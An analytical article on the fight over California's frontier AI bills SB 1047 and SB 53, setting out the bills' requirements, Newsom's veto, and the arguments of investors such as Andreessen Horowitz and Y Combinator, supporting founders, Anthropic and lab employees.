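# How founders and investors divided over California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

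## The two bills and the people who fought over them

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to plan and test against catastrophic harm, and it would have let California's attorney general sue those who took too little care. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It focuses on disclosure, and the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, presented it as a way to turn developers' voluntary safety commitments into law.

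The split over SB 1047 did not follow company size or who would have had to comply. Startup investors and founders ran the most public campaign against the bill, although Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, assured them that it reached "only large labs, not startups". Anthropic expected to fall under the bill but moved towards supporting it. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while mostly exempting smaller ones, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This support was qualified, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) noted that the letter did not endorse the bill. The other large developers did not follow Anthropic, and ThePrint reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all wrote to Wiener with concerns.

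One person and four organizations recur throughout the dispute. Scott Wiener is a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that, in its reply to Wiener, reported over $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI companies (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Y Combinator, led by chief executive Garry Tan, is an accelerator, which takes stakes in very young companies and coaches their founders. Anthropic is a San Francisco AI developer led by chief executive Dario Amodei. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government rather than California should regulate frontier models.

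### Frontier models, training compute and venture capital

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defined frontier models more strictly, as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models (quoted in Akin Gump's *California Senate Bill 294*, 2023). Capability is hard to use as the threshold for a law whose duties begin before training, because developers cannot fully know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. SB 1047 instead used the amount and cost of computing.

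Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers call these operations FLOP. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The bill's rules for computing clusters began at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of that size would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach the threshold. When Wiener wrote to the investors in July 2024, no publicly released model had reached it. He defended the threshold as a way to leave out models that testers had already checked for highly hazardous capabilities. Compute is an indirect measure of danger, and critics attacked its use for that reason.

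The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People on both sides usually called such models "open source". Nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it from customers. People who build or depend on open models were therefore especially worried by rules about shutdown and later modification.

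Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and profit if those companies grow. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade body that asked Newsom for a veto (NVCA, 2024), said that firms pool money from pension funds, endowments and foundations, invest it in companies that may lose money for years, and often take board seats. A fund typically lasts ten to fifteen years, so its managers have reason to care about the rules a company will face if it succeeds, as well as those it faces today.

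### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which amendments in August had softened, tied its duties to "covered models". These were models trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds were set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. The term "frontier model" had no legal force in the bill, as Wiener had to point out after Y Combinator warned that it might cover Google's search algorithm.

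The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included losses on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

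Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out a testing procedure, explained how testing would account for later modification of the model, and named the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. A senior employee was responsible for carrying it out. The public would see a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

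Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and means taking the precautions a reasonable developer would take. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model. No agency had to approve a training run or a release. The developer judged the risk itself and had to defend that judgement if the state later challenged it.

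Further duties applied once a model was in use. From 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut them off.

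The bill protected employees who went to the attorney general or the labor commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report a dangerous model even if it was too small for the bill's other duties and the employer had broken no law. The bill also protected contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

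The attorney general would have enforced the bill. A violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Damages could have been added to the penalty. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to act or to stop, and Anthropic still worried that this power allowed intervention before any harm had occurred. In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

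The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to computing power for research. The bill supplied no money for it, and a 14-member consortium would draw up a framework only after the legislature had appropriated funds. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, would approve the state's regulations and guidance.

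### From outline to veto

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill", which California lawmakers use to gather comment before they draft full text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, already included most of the later bill's structure: safety testing, disclosure of plans to the state, liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on large cloud customers, and CalCompute. Wiener later wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he asked for feedback that year.

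Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, with three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. His office's first announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promised no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

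Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed SB 1047 since February, but startup investors grew vocal only in late spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Y Combinator organised an open letter in June, and more than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Wiener answered both firms with a point-by-point rebuttal on 1 July, and Andreessen Horowitz published its own rebuttal on 2 August. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division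 is".

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's office announced slightly different totals at the time. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, although the bill had become milder.

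Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's threshold, which was based on cost and computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and could adapt as the technology changed, and he warned against curtailing innovation.

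Little of this matches the investors' case. Newsom did not mention startups or open-source developers, and his first objection is a reason to cover more models, not fewer. That objection was partly valid, since the state could have lowered the bill's compute threshold from 2027 but not its $100 million floor, so the bill would still not have covered a cheap, dangerous model. He also rejected two of the opponents' arguments, writing that there was a real problem to solve and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI (2024), by contrast, had urged federal policies in place of "a patchwork of state laws".

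In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this input while there was still time to amend it. The veto message gives Newsom's public reasons but doesn't show how much the lobbying influenced him. Newsom went on to convene a working group on frontier models, whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

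### Three explanations for who took which side

Participants explained one another's positions in three ways, which are worth separating because they predict different things.

Business interest is the most familiar explanation. People oppose rules that cost them money and support rules that leave them better off, even when the rules place no duty on them directly. An investor could lose money if a portfolio company grew into a covered developer, or if the supplier of a model the company relied on held back its next release. Gains can be indirect too. Goldman reported that many critics of AI regulation feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving a few established developers at the expense of competitors and the public. But self-interest can explain either support or opposition from the same company. Anthropic already had a policy much like the protocol the bill required, so the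 law might have burdened less careful rivals more, though it would also have exposed Anthropic to new penalties. Self-interest therefore explains little unless someone specifies beforehand which gains and losses should matter most.

Predisposition is a general political attitude, such as distrust of regulation, that a person holds before a bill appears. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, attributed this kind of attitude to venture capitalists when he said they would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". He was an advocate for the bill, and his remark is not evidence of what its opponents thought. His claim can still be tested, because amendments should not change the position of someone who opposes the bill regardless of its content.

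Risk belief covers how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether precautions by developers could prevent it. Anthropic saw a potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. Andreessen Horowitz argued that building weapons of mass destruction and mounting large cyberattacks were already crimes, and called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil". People who disagree this much about the risk could agree on every compliance cost and still reach opposite verdicts on the bill. People who share the same fear can also disagree about what to do. In his letter, Amodei attributed part of the experts' disagreement to the speed of progress, which makes rules urgent but also leaves the best safety practices unsettled. He had said in June that the regulation in SB 1047 came too early.

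The three explanations are hard to separate in practice, because people choose employers and investments partly by what they believe about AI, and then spend their days among colleagues who believe the same. Cases are informative when the explanations predict different outcomes, such as when two developers with similar businesses take opposite positions, or when one investor faces two different bills. SB 53 provides the second kind of case, because the same senator put a narrower proposal before many of the same firms a year after SB 1047.

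## Why Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and many founders opposed SB 1047

Startup investors objected to SB 1047 in four letters. Y Combinator and more than 140 founders wrote to two Assembly committee chairs in June 2024, as Gardiner and Korte reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter on 2 August, citing the bill's clauses and case law. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 6 August (NVCA (2024)) and asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September. Wiener published his reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July and amended the bill substantially on 15 August, so the first three letters were written against a stricter bill than the one that reached the governor.

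### Punishing misuse instead of regulating models

Opponents mainly argued that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm and should not regulate how models are built. In its letter, Y Combinator placed responsibility "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, asked for "zero liability at the model layer" (Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). He compared models to databases, and the bill to a law making carmakers pay for every accident involving a car its driver had modified. On this view, nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose tool, and developers will release less if they are held responsible for every use.

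Andreessen Horowitz also argued in its letter that American technology regulation usually begins when a product reaches consumers. The firm said that even strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to companies that sell or distribute something defective. It was right that SB 1047 was a departure for software, because the bill's duties began before training and would have bound a developer who never sold a model.

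Supporters replied that the law should hold responsible whoever can prevent the harm. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* accepted that people who deploy AI in dangerous settings should bear responsibility, but argued that the cost of harm should fall on those best placed to avert it, including developers. Midha's car comparison supports their case as much as his, because carmakers have to meet safety standards even though drivers are responsible for their own crashes. The disagreement depends on whether developers can find and reduce dangerous capabilities before release. The duties would mostly produce paperwork if testing can't predict misuse, but if testing works, a law aimed only at users gives up the best chance to stop someone who is planning mass murder and won't be deterred by a fine.

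Midha also overstated the bill's requirements by saying developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the same clause in its August letter.

The firm argued that the harms were already illegal, citing federal statutes on weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer crime. Those statutes punish attackers but don't require developers to check whether their models would help one, so the argument is convincing only to someone who already accepts that developers should have no such duty.

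Wiener also cited existing law, but to defend the bill. He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law. He described liability under SB 1047 as far narrower, because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had then occurred.

Andreessen Horowitz read the bill more accurately than its author did on this point. Its letter cited the power to seek a court order to shut down or delete a model, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. Neither is a normal remedy for negligence. The final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe. The firm's argument that contracts between developers and users already block most negligence claims was less convincing, because the court decision it cited concerns purely financial losses.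 SB 1047 was mainly about deaths and wrecked infrastructure, and the victims would seldom have had a contract with the developer.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which was the most disputed claim in the fight over the bill. It had a basis in the draft, which required developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. As quoted by Andreessen Horowitz, the draft required the certificate to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

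Wiener called the claim "categorically false". Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, he wrote, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. A month later Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct". California's test is wilfulness, which the firm defined as a willingness to commit the act together with knowledge of the relevant facts. It then argued more narrowly that executives, who would be swearing to judgements about risk, might fear prosecution for leaving out a terrible but unlikely outcome. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, it said, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by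 analysts.

Wiener was right about Y Combinator's claim, because a developer who tested a model honestly, reported the results and missed a way to misuse it would not have committed perjury. But an executive who concealed a test result, or swore to an assessment they did not believe, could have faced prosecution. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traced the jail claim to this penalty for lying about a model's design or testing. Andreessen Horowitz's public statement that the bill would impose "in some cases criminal liability" was therefore true but easy to misread. The firm's worry about over-cautious lawyers is plausible but hard to test. It supports using a civil penalty or limiting the certificate to facts, either of which the bill could have accommodated.

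Other groups repeated the stronger version of the claim. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome of anyone's use of their tool and could face a perjury charge if they failed. The venture capital association more accurately warned in August of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities".

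Wiener removed the perjury penalty on 15 August, along with the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office that would have received the certificates, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the bill. The association's September letter does not mention prison. Some opponents still objected to the bill. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the startup Kentauros AI, had told Goldman in July that "the essence of the bill remains the same" despite amendments, and gave the perjury certificate as an example. He still signed a public request for a veto in September.

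### Vague standards

In its letter, Y Combinator warned that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", as ITPro quoted it. Andreessen Horowitz first objected to the definition of artificial intelligence, which used words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments" without defining them and so might cover ordinary software. Wiener replied that the definition followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and matched the European Union's AI Act, and that the bill's thresholds limited which systems it covered. Wiener's argument was stronger, because a broad definition of AI would not affect software that wasn't trained at enormous expense.

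Midha asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries, data purchases, human feedback and earlier training runs. The final text settled much of this by counting only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices.

The opponents' complaint about "reasonable assurance" was stronger. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the draft defined the phrase only by what it did not mean. The August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard courts have long applied, though not to frontier models. The firm also noted that auditors had no agreed AI safety benchmarks to audit against, a problem the change of wording did not fix.

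Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, raised an objection that the investors' letters missed. He wrote to Newsom that the law would freeze current safety practice and make new methods a legal risk, because a developer who has to guess what a court will find reasonable is safest doing what everyone else does. The final bill gives this some support, since a court would have compared each developer's protocol with its peers'. But the comparison would also have made the standard less vague, because companies would have had to publish redacted protocols that the others could read. Chilson's objection is strongest for a developer with an unusual safety method that has no track record.

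In July, Wiener had asked Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator to suggest clearer language. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz asked him to reconsider the perjury certificate but proposed no replacement wording for any clause. As an alternative, Midha proposed the principles of targeting misuse, putting security ahead of safety, and promoting open source.

### Companies leaving, and China gaining

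Y Combinator argued that companies outside California would avoid the bill's burdens, which would create "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, as California's privacy law does. A company that moved would still be covered unless it also left the Californian market.

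Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such clause and did not require a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or have any other link to the state. Courts presume that a state's law stops at its borders, so the firm concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. The gap in the drafting was real, but it does not fully support Y Combinator's claim. A court might well have treated offering a model to Californians as conduct inside California, and no company could have counted on the opposite ruling.

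Neither side had much evidence about whether companies would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz cited figures from CompTIA, an industry association, that ranked California ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and showed San Francisco and San Jose losing technology jobs. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is evidence that companies will keep products out of strict jurisdictions, which hurts the people who live there, but it is weak evidence about where companies will put their offices. An analysis by Encina Advisors predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

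Wiener told founders at a Y Combinator event that technology companies had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and it did not happen. The venture capital association reported that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion raised by over 850 of them in 2024. It presented this as what California stood to lose, and added that even a slight migration would hurt a state budget that depends on capital gains taxes. But the figures also show how strong the state's pull was, since investors had committed the money in a state they already considered heavily regulated. Neither side could show how much one more law would change. At least one founder, Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, which works on open models, told Newsom that his company had begun moving its offices out of California.

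Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, which made it the worst time to add burdens. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking method he had helped devise.

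Wiener did not discuss China in his July letter. Stoica's reasoning was sound if the bill would have stopped American companies from publishing their models, which is a separate dispute. His prediction was never tested, because Newsom vetoed the bill. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway, so American developers could lose that lead without SB 1047, though the bill might have made this happen sooner.

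### Could one state regulate this?

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that trade too heavily, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits close to nothing, and noted that a majority of the justices had reaffirmed the balancing test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023.

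The letter does not mention that California won the pork case, in which the Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farmers were elsewhere. The firm's conclusion also depends on its estimate of the bill's benefits. A judge who thought the bill slightly reduced the chance of a mass-casualty attack would see a large benefit to Californians and might reach the opposite conclusion. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that developers could escape the bill by moving, because a law that applies only within California burdens interstate commerce much less. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide the question.

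The venture capital association wanted uniform national rules. It warned that SB 1047 would add state criteria on top of Biden's executive order, which already required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the federal government. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had told Bloomberg that a future administration could rescind the order, and that SB 1047 would turn the same practice into law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This was a serious weakness in relying on federal policy for anyone who thought the testing worthwhile.

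### How the opponents campaigned

Midha ended his interview of 19 June by telling listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly member and post their objections online, where legislators would see them. He said that founders and investors felt "blindsided", although Wiener had published his outline nine months earlier. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz claimed on stopsb1047.com, the site with the form letter, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called its founders' letter "grassroots" and said it had come together in less than 48 hours.

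Some of the opposition's letters shared text. Goldman quoted an open letter from Andreessen Horowitz which warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. The public veto letter in September contained an almost identical sentence. The last paragraph of the venture capital association's August letter opens with the closing sentence of the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which a group of think tanks sent in June. The association's warning about capital gains taxes also closely follows that letter. The association seems to have worked from an old draft of the bill, too. It quoted a test about "hazardous capability" that does not match the wording Andreessen Horowitz had quoted four days earlier, and it placed the Frontier Model Division in a different department from the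 one Goldman had reported in July. Organisations often share drafts in a lobbying campaign, but this means the number of letters overstates how many people had examined the bill for themselves.

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill by the end, outnumbering supporters more than three to one, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies.

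Public records don't show how much money any of them spent on SB 1047. California's disclosure forms list the bills an employer lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each. One Amazon filing, for example, lists SB 1047 alongside other bills, alcohol policy and warehouses (California Target Book, *AB 1008* (2024)). Amazon spent more than $918,000 on all its lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, its highest quarterly total on record (CalMatters (2024)). Google's far larger total that quarter included payments to groups that advertised against two bills on funding journalism.

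OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Lovely's article, which is hostile to the campaign, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers, without naming the person. It also traced how the opponents' claims spread. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown rule would devastate open source, and several members of Congress wrote to Newsom with their own objections. Nancy Pelosi cited both when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members.

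The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, and neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the venture capital association mentioned them in theirs. After the fight over the bill ended, Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner and one of the bill's loudest critics, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", according to Fortune (2024).

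### Who signed the request for a veto

The public veto letter, headed *Open Letter*, is the best record of the individuals who opposed the final version of the bill. Its website listed 228 signatures in mid-September, but four people appear twice, so there were 224 signatories. They divide as follows by the role each person gave.

| Role given | People |
|---|---|
| Founders, co-founders and chief executives | 79 |
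| Other company staff, including chief technology officers | 66 |
| Academics and students | 21 |
| Investors | 18 |
| Staff of advocacy groups and think tanks | 14 |
| Others, including retired people and those who named no employer | 26 |

These categories overlap because some technology chiefs probably also founded their companies, and people often hold more than one post. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, but he was also Meta's chief scientist. Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor and did not mention Databricks. Three of the investors came from Andreessen Horowitz. Thirteen signatures came from two startups, Black Forest Labs and Kindo, and five of the 14 from advocacy groups came from the Abundance Institute. Five employees of Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed.

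The signers chose to fill in a form on a page that asked for a veto, so their number cannot show what share of founders opposed SB 1047. Even if all 79 founders and chief executives ran separate Californian AI startups, those would be less than 2 percent of the 4,200 that the venture capital association counted. The founders of the others may have opposed the bill, supported it or never heard of it.

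The page also has 88 comments, two from people not on the list of signatures. Twelve contain only placeholder text. The other 76 give these reasons, with some comments counted more than once.

| Reason given | Comments |
|---|---|
| Harm to innovation, or to California's or America's lead in AI | 43 |
| Harm to open-source AI | 16 |
| Regulatory capture, or gains for large companies or the bill's backers | 11 |
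| Too early to regulate | 11 |
| Doubt that the feared risks are real | 10 |
| Regulate harmful uses instead of models | 10 |
| Vague or uncertain standards | 6 |

Of the 43 comments about innovation and competitiveness, 23 included none of the other reasons in the table. Many were a single sentence, such as "Don't make us leave California!" The comments about open source tended to be more specific. Cole Roberts, who runs the healthcare company Tulip Trials, said his company could not do its work without open models. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech said open models were the only way a small startup like his could compete with large companies.

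Few commenters made the investors' legal arguments. One mentioned interstate commerce, two named China, and nobody mentioned perjury or jail, perhaps because Wiener had removed the perjury penalty a month before. More commenters doubted the danger itself. For example, a software engineer predicted that "AI panic will look silly by 2028", and Kindo's chief executive wrote a long attack on the effective altruism movement, some of whose donors fund AI safety groups. Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was unusual in calling the risks "worth worry", but he wanted the state to assess them better before it passed a law.

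## Founders, lab employees and Anthropic in support of SB 1047

SB 1047 also had supporters inside the AI industry. Several founders wrote letters supporting it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of the largest developers signed a statement in its favor. Anthropic at first withheld its support but later judged the amended bill probably worthwhile. The founders agreed with the opponents that California should not burden small companies, but did not think this bill would. All these supporters believed that developers could do a great deal to prevent a catastrophe before anyone misused their models.

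### Notion and Imbue

Notion, a San Francisco company, sells a productivity application that had over 100 million users in 2024. It builds its AI features on models that other companies train. Simon Last, a co-founder, signed the company's letter of 16 August to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses. Notion (2024) expected no new burdens from the bill and was not worried about indirect effects from rules on its model suppliers.

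Last's main argument was that leaving safety to application companies alone would be "an unrealistic and crippling burden". An application company can test its own product, but it did not train the underlying model and is badly placed to find out whether that model could help someone build a weapon. He also expected that a disaster involving one AI product would damage public trust in the others.

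Y Combinator proposed holding responsible the people who abuse AI tools. But a bioterrorist may be dead, abroad or unidentified by the time anyone sues, and the next obvious defendant is the company whose product the attacker used. If legislators ruled out duties on model developers, they might turn to companies like Notion instead. Y Combinator did not ask for that, and Last did not say it had, but the possibility gives startups a business reason to want rules for models.

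Opponents had argued that the feared harms were already crimes. Last replied that laws against murder don't make background checks on guns unnecessary. The comparison supports acting before a crime happens, but it fits the bill's main duties less well, because a background check screens the buyer, while SB 1047 mostly required developers to test the product. The bill's closest equivalent to a background check was its rule that cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

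He also thought moderate rules would protect the industry from worse ones, because a serious AI accident could lead to "knee-jerk overregulation". Even a founder who dislikes regulation could support the bill for this reason.

Part of the letter corrected the bill's critics. Last pointed out that the shutdown rule covered only models under a developer's control, so a company that published an open model would not have had to recall other people's copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had described the rule the same way in June. Last also defended the compute threshold, arguing that the amount of computing used in training strongly predicts what a model can do. But he gave the standard of care as "reasonable assurance", which amendments had replaced with "reasonable care" the day before. Like the venture capital association, he seems to have worked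 from an old draft, though his mistake made the bill look stricter than it had become.

Last also overgeneralized when he wrote that the bill did not regulate startups. A startup with enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google. The AI startup Imbue described itself as one of the few companies that might train one, and still thought the bill struck "an appropriate balance". On the cost of compliance, Imbue's letter deserves more weight than Notion's, because Notion faced no such cost. But Imbue went too far in calling itself "proof" that all frontier developers could adopt strong safety practices and remain competitive, since it had only said that it might build covered models in the future.

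### How many founders and investors supported the bill

The Assembly committee's analysis for its 18 June hearing lists every organisation that had registered a position. It names 39 supporters, including the three sponsors, and 19 opponents. Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if legislators amended the bill, and two trade groups opposed it unless it was amended.

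About fifteen of the 39 supporters appear to have been companies, including AE Studio, Gladstone AI and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Two venture capital firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, also registered. Many of the rest were AI safety organisations or student groups, such as Redwood Research and MIT AI Alignment. Because the list draws heavily on people who already worked on AI risk, it is weaker evidence of what founders in general thought.

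Trade associations made up most of the opposition in June. Some had little to do with AI, such as the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association. No venture capital firm or AI startup had yet registered against the bill. The balance on the official lists reversed over the summer, while Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned, and by the end opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

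The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, named Notion, Imbue and Magic as startup supporters in their statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Magic had already published its own safety framework. Together with the June list, this puts around twenty companies and venture firms on record for the bill. More than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter against it, about seven times as many.

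That ratio compares organised campaigns, and founders' opinions may have been divided differently. Y Combinator could approach the many companies it had funded, whereas the sponsors had no comparable network of startups. Signing was easy on both sides, since supporters also had a joint letter, sent by The Future Society and a group of labs and startups. When NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, wrote to the Assembly opposing the bill on behalf of "our nation's venture capital (VC) investors", at least two venture capital firms had already supported it.

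The bill's sponsors said that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and xAI founder Elon Musk had also praised it. They mentioned both men alongside Anthropic, separately from their coalition's members. Buterin was a sympathetic outsider, so his praise is weak evidence of what founders of AI companies thought.

### Lab employees who contradicted their employers

Employees of the large developers influenced SB 1047 months before they endorsed it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate governance structures would not overcome those incentives. The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from the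 letter.

The committee also recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener expanded the bill to provide it. The Markup explained that existing law mainly protected employees who reported a violation of state law. California had few laws on dangerous AI models, so an employee could discover a serious risk and have no violation to report. The bill would have protected employees who disclosed such risks and barred employers from blocking the disclosures.

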